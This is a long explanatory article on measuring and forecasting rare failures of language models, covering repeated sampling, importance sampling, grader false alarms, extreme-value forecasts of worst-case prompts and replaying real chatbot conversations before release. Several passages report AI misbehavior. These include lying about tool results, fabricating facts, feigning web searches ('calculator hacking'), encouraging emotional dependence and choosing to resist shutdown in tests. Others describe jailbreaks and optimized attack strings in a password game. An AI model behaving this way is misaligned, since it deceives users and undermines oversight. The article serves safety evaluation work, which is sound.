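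| 1 | 0.01% | 95% | 10,000% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 316% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0003% | 10% |

Far fewer answers are enough to find out what a model usually does. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four small open models. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the majority verdict from three answers matched the one from all 20 for 95% of the requests. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, but three harmless answers rule out only failure probabilities above 63%.

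### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. The requests come from the StrongREJECT benchmark and use none of the known tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Five small open models answered them at temperature 1, and each model also gave one answer under greedy decoding. A small language model graded every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers graded 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

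| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share was 74%. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer each time has a 63% chance of being counted, although someone who sends it once will almost certainly get a harmless answer. The figure would probably be higher with 100,000 samples.

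The number of samples changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were tied under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but to more requests than Qwen after about 1,000 samples per request.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A answers two out of 100 requests harmfully half of the time and never fails on the others. Model B can fail on 50 of the requests, but on each it gives a harmful answer only once in 1,000 times. If a tester sends each request once, A will give one harmful answer on average and B will give 0.05. If the tester sends each request 10,000 times, A will fail at least once on two requests and B on all 50. B is safer for a population of users who each ask once, so ranking by average failure probability suits that case. Ranking by the number of requests with at least one harmful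 answer suits the case of someone who will ask thousands of times, against whom A is safer.

### What greedy decoding fixes

Greedy decoding skips improbable tokens, so a company that uses it in its product avoids most of these rare failures. But this protects only users of products that use greedy decoding, and when a harmful answer is the most probable one, everyone who enters the prompt gets it.

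Greedy answers, generated at temperature 0, also vary a little. Larsen ran each request five times at every temperature and had a language model label the answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed at least once for 5–12% of the requests, depending on the model, compared with 13–24% at temperature 1. Some of the changes came from the grader. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to 154 requests, but the grader gave mixed labels to nine of those sets.

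The main cause of the remaining variation is how servers group requests, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round, the order affects the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this is worst in reasoning models, because their chains of working are long and an early difference can affect everything after it. These differences only change the choice between tokens that are almost equally probable, so repeating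 a greedy test 10,000 times can't replace sampling.

A compromise is to use greedy decoding only for the start of an answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that generates the first few tokens greedily and keeps them if they begin a refusal, even when the rest of the system samples at a high temperature. A few tokens are enough because refusals start so similarly. Of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful requests, 87 began with the same four words. Other prompts got a harmless greedy answer rather than a refusal. At temperature 2, graders labeled 0.72–1.40% of the sampled answers to these prompts harmful. The paper calls this a low risk, but unless most of those labels were false alarms, it is about 100 times the rate of 1 in 10,000.

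Rewording a request can change how often a model fails, which neither greedy decoding nor 10,000 samples of one prompt can show. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers checked a subset of 100 requests by collecting 100 answers directly. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of these requests with the original wording and to 31% with the worst rewording. Predicting failures on untried prompts is a separate problem that requires estimates from many prompts.

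### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The five models gave more than 15 million answers in the main experiment, which is too many for routine testing. Importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events, can reduce the number needed. The tester draws answers from a proposal model, a modified version of the original that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

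If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the proposal model gives it, the estimate from *k* answers is

(1/*k*) Σ_i *h_i* *P*(*x_i*) / *Q*(*x_i*)

Here *h_i* is 1 if the grader counts answer *i* as a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio *P*/*Q* is the answer's weight. If the proposal model gives an answer a thousand times as often as the original model does, each appearance of that answer has a weight of 1/1000.

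One of Angell and colleagues' test questions asks about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist. Suppose that there are only three possible answers, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Original model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no such animal | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Made-up facts about its courtship | 0.008% | 30% | 0.00027 |
| Made-up facts about its eggs | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

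Out of 1,000 answers from the proposal model, roughly 300 will be about courtship and 200 about eggs. Their weights add up to 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 4%. The original model would produce no failures in 1,000 answers 90% of the time, and it would need about 7.5 million answers to match the 4% error.

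The method can go badly wrong if the proposal model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model made up facts about eggs in 0.008% of its answers and about courtship in 0.002%, while the proposal model produced an answer about eggs only once in 10,000. About nine times out of ten, a set of 1,000 answers would include nothing about eggs, and the estimate would be roughly a fifth of the true rate. When an egg answer did appear, its weight of 0.8 would raise the estimate to about eight times the true rate. The estimates would be correct on average, but hardly any would be close to the true rate.

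Real answers make this harder, because they often contain hundreds of tokens and the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Weights can therefore differ enormously, and a few answers can dominate the sum. This helps explain why the real reduction in samples is so much smaller than in the example. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10–20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar results.

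They tested it on hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy, two kinds of failure that can occur with ordinary questions. For each, they asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B 20 leading questions. In one sycophancy question, the user says that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated and asks whether the model agrees. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the failure being tested, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50.

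The researchers compared the estimates with the rates they found in 10,000 direct samples. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. This is expected from the formula 1/√(*np*), since the relative error of direct sampling grows as failures become rarer.

They also say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, although at that rate 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. This is hard to confirm for any single prompt, because at that rate their reference figure from 10,000 samples has a relative error of 100%. In a similar comparison on the harmful requests, they also left out requests that produced no failures in the 10,000 samples. A request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would be left out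 37% of the time, and when it was kept, its reference figure would be equal to the true rate or above it. The evidence is much stronger for failures that occur about once in 1,000 answers. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by direct sampling.

Agreeing too readily about work schedules is also hardly a gross error. The method estimates the rate of whatever the grader detects, so measuring how often a model gives dangerous doses requires a grader that can recognize them and a proposal model that gives them more often.

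Importance sampling also requires the probability of every sampled answer under both models, and Angell and colleagues needed the original model's weights, the numbers that define it, to make the proposal model. Developers have both for their own models, and anyone can get them for open models. Outside testers of a closed model usually can't, so they have to rely on direct sampling or the developer's help. The experiments covered only single questions and models that don't reason before they answer. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations, but the importance weights would probably vary even more over longer text.

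In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to prompts instead of answers, to estimate how often a random prompt would make a model produce a particular token. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) started with one answer and repeatedly proposed edits, accepting or rejecting each so that unusual answers came up more often. They tried this on the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so it is not yet clear how well it would work for safety failures.

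### When most flagged answers are false alarms

These calculations assume the grader is always right. Suppose it catches every real failure but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a million answers will contain about 100 failures, and the grader will flag those along with about 1,000 harmless answers. Only about 9% of the flagged answers are real failures, and the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the false alarms increase at the same rate as the failures.

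Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often its users see posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out that false alarms matter far more than missed cases when violations are rare. A grader that misses a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by a tenth, but even a tiny false alarm rate can double the estimate.

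If the grader's error rates are known, a standard formula corrects the estimate:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *m* is the share of answers that the grader flags, *f* is its false alarm rate, and *r* is the share of real failures that it catches. In the example, *m* is 0.11%, *f* is 0.1% and *r* is 1, which gives a true failure rate of 0.01%. But if *f* were 0.09%, the true rate would be twice as high, and if *f* were 0.11%, there might be no failures. People would have to check about ten million harmless answers to estimate *f* with a standard error of a tenth of the true failure rate.

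The correction is much more useful for ordinary scores than for rare failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which about 200 answers with human labels are enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. Such an interval would be fine for a model that gets 70% of its answers right, but it is far too wide to measure a failure rate of 0.01%.

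Second-stage review, in which people read the flagged answers, is a much better remedy for rare failures. In the example, they could read all 1,100 flagged answers per million, or read a random 300 and estimate that 9% are real failures, give or take about 3 points. That estimate would put the failure rate between roughly 0.6 and 1.4 in 10,000, assuming the grader missed no failures.

Reviewers have to choose more carefully which flagged answers to check after importance sampling, because a false alarm can have far more weight than a real failure. In the octopus example, the harmless answer has a weight of 2.0. If the grader wrongly flags it once in 1,000 draws, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the true failure rate. Reviewers should therefore start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights. Similarly, when Pinterest's measured rate jumps, it sends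 experts the flagged posts that most influence the estimate.

A second automatic grader is cheaper than human graders but may not be good enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged, most of them from attacks designed to get around safety training. They judged 1,437 of the answers (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, but 22% fits its statement that the most harmless ratings were also the most common.

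The researchers then gave four other automatic graders a set of flagged answers, half of which were truly harmful. The graders were right only slightly more than half the time. The paper's conclusion that such graders are little better than a coin flip at judging attacks is too broad, because the set left out every answer the first grader had not flagged, including all the obvious refusals. But a second-stage grader would face this kind of set, so the result is a serious warning against relying on one.

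Having several graders vote did not solve the problem either, because on some topics nearly all of them made the same wrong judgment. Voting worked better at Pinterest, where the majority vote of three models scored within two points of a single human reviewer on a combined measure of accuracy, but the graders there were judging ordinary posts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before deciding that a model fails on it. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being real, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is real. False alarms on the same request probably have similar causes, though, so the true chance may be lower.

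Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can make mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a single false alarm is enough to count the request as having a harmful answer. If the grader had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, about 63% of the requests would count even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the grader's false alarm rate was usually well below 1 in 1,000. On 82% of the requests, it flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers, whereas that rate would have produced about ten flags for each request. But false alarms may be more common with models that refuse less plainly, so some of the gap between Llama's 74% and Olmo's 18% could come from how the two models write. People would have to read a sample of the flagged answers to find out how much.

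Reading the flagged answers can't reveal failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic grader that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that handle customers' transactions. In one part of the study it flagged nothing, and no correction formula can recover the true rate from zero flags. People can also read a random sample of the unflagged answers, but the rule of 3 applies to that sample too. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, the grader could still be missing a failure in 1 out of every 1,000 answers, ten times the rate the tester was trying to measure.

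Reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the answers that seem risky and weighting the results to compensate. This is importance sampling again. At Pinterest, choosing posts this way raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. But the preference for risky items has to be moderate. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that a very strong preference made the margin of error nearly three times as wide as a moderate one, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled had huge weights and dominated the estimate.

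## Forecasting failures that a small test does not show

Ten thousand answers to one prompt show how often a model fails on that prompt, but a popular chatbot receives billions of prompts, and hardly any of them appear in a test. If one prompt in 100,000 makes a model likely to give dangerous advice, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a million prompts from users would contain about ten. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict these failures from the small test. They measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts.

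### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

The method uses the failure probability, *p*, of each test prompt, which can differ widely between prompts even when every answer in the test was harmless. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest *p* is a rough estimate of the value that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the second-highest is a rough estimate for one in 500. The aim is to estimate the value that one prompt in 100,000 or one in a million would reach.

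To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The score is −2.22 for a failure probability of 0.0001, −1.93 for 0.001, and 0.37 for 0.5. It rises without limit as *p* approaches 1, so a forecast can never give a probability above 1.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, says that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, then for high scores its logarithm is close to a straight line:

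log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score *ψ_n* that one prompt in *n* exceeds, set the share to 1/*n*. The logarithm of 1/*n* is −log *n*, so

−log *n* = *aψ_n* + *b*

*ψ_n* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

Jones and colleagues print log *n* − *b* in the last formula, which does not follow from the previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), who tested the method independently in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with a plus sign.

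Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 fails with probability 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.001. Then −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the trend follows a straight line, −log *p* falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | −log *p* of the worst prompt | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
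| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Here *a* is about −8.0 and *b* is about −22.4. With the wrong sign, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 99% instead of 2%. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since forecasts that far off would have been obvious in the results.

### What to forecast

Each figure in the table is a worst-prompt risk, the highest failure probability among *n* prompts. This risk matters most when someone who finds a prompt that causes a failure can keep reusing it.

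Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. A tester finds it by solving the same line for *n*. In the example, about one prompt in 6.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* prompts once:

1 − (1 − *p_1*)(1 − *p_2*) ⋯ (1 − *p_n*)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If the riskiest 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts in the example all follow the line, they will produce about 0.5 failures on average. The chance of at least one failure is then about 40%, although the worst prompt fails only 2% of the time.

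### Tests with up to 90,000 prompts

For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, all meant to get harmful information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They mostly calculated the probability that the model would reply with a specific harmful sentence, rather than sampling answers. This is quick and gives an exact figure however small the probability is.

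They then made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. As a baseline, which they call the log-normal method, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten.

| Measure | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk: average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
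| Worst-prompt risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behavior frequency: average error in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts: average error in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was clearly better, and its errors were more often on the safe side. Its forecasts of worst-prompt risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. A developer who makes only one forecast can't tell whether it is among that 28%. Larger tests help, since the average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

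A model can word the same harmful information in many ways, so one exact sentence is also a poor proxy for it. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword indicating harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while assuming that deployment would bring nothing worse than the worst test prompt was off by a factor of about 3. This test is more realistic but also easier, because the failures were common enough to appear in a few hundred answers. Measuring rarer failures would require something like importance sampling.

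Angell and colleagues combined the two methods. They used their estimates for 30% of the reworded harmful requests to predict the risk from the worst prompt among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

Jones and colleagues also forecast failures that do not depend on a malicious user. They had Claude write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to resist being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no system prompt in the test made the bad answer the more likely one. On those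 questions, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

None of these tests covers more than a thousandfold increase in prompts, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. A line that fits well over three powers of ten can still bend over the next three. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over the larger range too, because the line extends only a little further on a logarithmic plot. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, describes checking extrapolations as extremely difficult in practice.

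### Kinds of prompt that the test lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the forecast's error to noise, because ten prompts is a small sample and another test would have a different top ten. This noise remains even if the true scores lie exactly on a line, and it usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. Another part of the error comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they climb more slowly.

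The most worrying error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test does not. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts are ordinary attempts to get it, but 0.32% end in a string of characters that a program has optimized to break the model's defenses. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 contains about three. Without them in the test, the line describes only the ordinary attempts, which can't be used to predict how well the optimized strings will work.

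They designed that game to make the forecast fail, but it also failed on prompts from real people. They took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, whereas only a third of the forecasts had been too low in the earlier tests. One likely reason is that a model following a single set of instructions writes more uniform prompts than thousands of users do.

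To remedy this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its failures are easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. A model could lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model before and after training. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after.

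### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Instead of extrapolating, a tester can work toward a rare failure through milder versions of it. Engineers have long estimated the chance that a structure will fail with a method called subset simulation, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. If every answer of 20,000 tokens must first pass 479 tokens and then 992, then

P(20,000) = P(479) × P(992, given 479) × P(20,000, given 992)

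where each number stands for an answer of at least that length.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to language models with a method they call RareTrap. They estimate how often a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power, or repeat itself almost endlessly. The lengths above come from their run with the open model OLMo-3-7B:

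| Set of 1,000 prompts | Length to reach | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 479 tokens | 10% |
| Variations on those that reached 479 | 992 tokens | 10% |
| Variations on those that reached 992 | 20,000 tokens | 38.5% |

RareTrap sets each intermediate length so that a tenth of the answers reach it. It keeps the 100 prompts that produced those answers and makes small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new answer is still long enough. The changes also follow a rule that preserves how common each kind of prompt is. Without that rule, the procedure would find long answers but could not estimate how often they occur. The estimate, which took 2,800 prompts, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.00385, or about one prompt in 260.

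For a failure this common, the procedure reduces the number of prompts needed only modestly, since 2,800 random prompts would have produced about 11 failures. For a failure rate of one in a million, the procedure would take about 5,500 prompts. If the altered prompts were as informative as independent ones, the estimate would have a relative error of about 23%, and direct sampling would need nearly 19 million prompts to match it. The real error is larger because each altered prompt resembles the one it came from.

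Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's margin of error. They acknowledge that they have not checked much smaller probabilities.

RareTrap needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of the prompts. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user would have received no text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 20,000 tokens on 0.034% of the prompts, but a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to it, so this figure partly reflects the filter.

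Answer length suits this method because a tester can see an answer getting closer to the limit. A jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, has no such obvious scale. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) made one from the internal state of a second model that judges whether answers are safe, by measuring how far each answer's representation lay toward those of known jailbreaks. The estimates differed from reference values by an average of 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The scale also needed labeled examples of the right kind. When they switched to another style of attack without recalibrating, the error was about 42%.

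### Scoring estimates as small as one in a billion

Much of this work builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, in which Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model produce a particular token. They used tiny models with one to four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind to get reference probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods they tested could use only about 65,000 prompts.

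Besides importance sampling, Wu and Hilton tried a method that doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the failure. It records the model's internal state on each of the 65,000 prompts, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, enough for some to produce very rare outputs. Importance sampling did better overall, but it can't work when failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

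To compare methods, they needed a score that treats an estimate of one in a million as badly wrong when the truth is one in a billion. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, they used

*p*/*q* − log(*p*/*q*) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns because it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

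Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this with a family of scores:

∫ (*t* − *p*) / (*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *q*

The small number *ε* keeps the penalty for a zero finite, and *α* controls how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. With *α* = 2 and *ε* = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's score. With *α* = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets almost exactly the same penalty as one ten times too high. The researchers also rescale the scores so that errors on rarer events count as much as errors on more common ones.

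The choice of *α* changed which method won. At *α* = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method, a relative of subset simulation that works on a model's internal states, beat the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. At *α* = 2, the recombination method won because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model has reason to prefer *α* = 2, while a team with too many alarms to investigate might prefer 1.5. Even the reference values are uncertain at the bottom of the range, where a probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences.

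### A probability for which prompts?

All these methods estimate the chance of failure for prompts from a particular source, and that chance can be very different for prompts from another source. RareTrap's prompts are strings of about 40 tokens that a program selects using random numbers and a chosen model's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens. Eshra and colleagues ran the same tests with embeddings from different models. The table shows how often five of the models wrote at least 20,000 tokens.

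| Model | Prompts from its own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's rate differs by a factor of 59 between the columns, and it looks far worse than Mistral in the first but far better in the second. Eshra and colleagues accept this and describe their figures as reference measurements, not estimates of how often users will see the problem.

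Forecasts of misuse have the same limitation, though it is less visible. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts, all written by Claude from one set of instructions. A different writer would produce prompts with different risks. In another experiment, they used forecasts to decide whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku would find the riskier prompt on the same budget. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

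Wang and colleagues multiply the success rate of jailbreak attempts by the share of users who make them, so the failure rate they calculate depends on that share. Sampling from the model cannot show what the share is, however many samples are drawn. If attempts succeed 10% of the time, the failure rate is one in 10,000 when one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and one in 100,000 when one user in 10,000 is.

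A test can closely resemble real use and still fail to predict rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two prompt distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have very different worst prompts once the deployment is large enough. For example, replacing one prompt in ten million with a jailbreak that always works would hardly change a distribution, and a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it, but a billion prompts would include about 100 such jailbreaks. A mismatch between test and deployment prompts can also make forecasts much worse in a small deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

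A forecast from an artificial source can still help compare two versions of the same model. If a developer tries to fix a failure and its estimated rate on the same prompts falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the fix has probably helped with prompts of that kind. Comparisons between different models are riskier, as the results for Nemotron and Mistral show, so a tester should repeat them with several sources of prompts.

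Wu and Hilton's bolder suggestion for catastrophic behavior is to choose a distribution so broad that every possible prompt has some chance of appearing. A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere would then have a probability of catastrophic behavior above zero. But that probability could be far too small for any current method to estimate, and a harmless model might also fail on some bizarre prompt that nobody would send. They acknowledge that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

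For ordinary failures, it makes more sense to start from prompts that people have already sent. Jones and colleagues hope past use will be representative for many kinds of risk, but they expect attackers to adapt their prompts to each new model.

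## Replaying real conversations before release

The maker of a popular chatbot has records of many real conversations with its current model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI has its next model answer the prompts from such conversations and counts the bad replies. They use the rate of bad replies as the forecast, rather than extrapolating from the riskiest prompts as the extreme-value forecasts do. After release, they compare it with the rate in real conversations.

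### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. For example, a user might have asked the old model to explain a rental contract and then asked whether the deposit was refundable. The new model receives both messages and the old model's answer to the first, and answers the second.

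An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. For each kind already tracked, a language model with fixed instructions grades the replies. If it flags 40 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies. This keeps the comparison fair, but a forecast can closely match the rate measured after release even if many of the flags on both sides are false alarms.

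Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, held with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehavior on their list concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

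### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and the statistical tests they would use. They submitted the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviors, with rates per 100,000 replies.

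| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

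The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which nobody could have known from the old model's rate. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the real rate more than tripled. (In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web.)

### Compared with hard prompts

OpenAI's usual safety test uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable replies to 21% of the test's harassment prompts, but only 0.06% of its replies in real use counted as harassment. The test score is therefore useless for estimating the real rate, though a higher score than the previous model's might still suggest that the real rate will rise.

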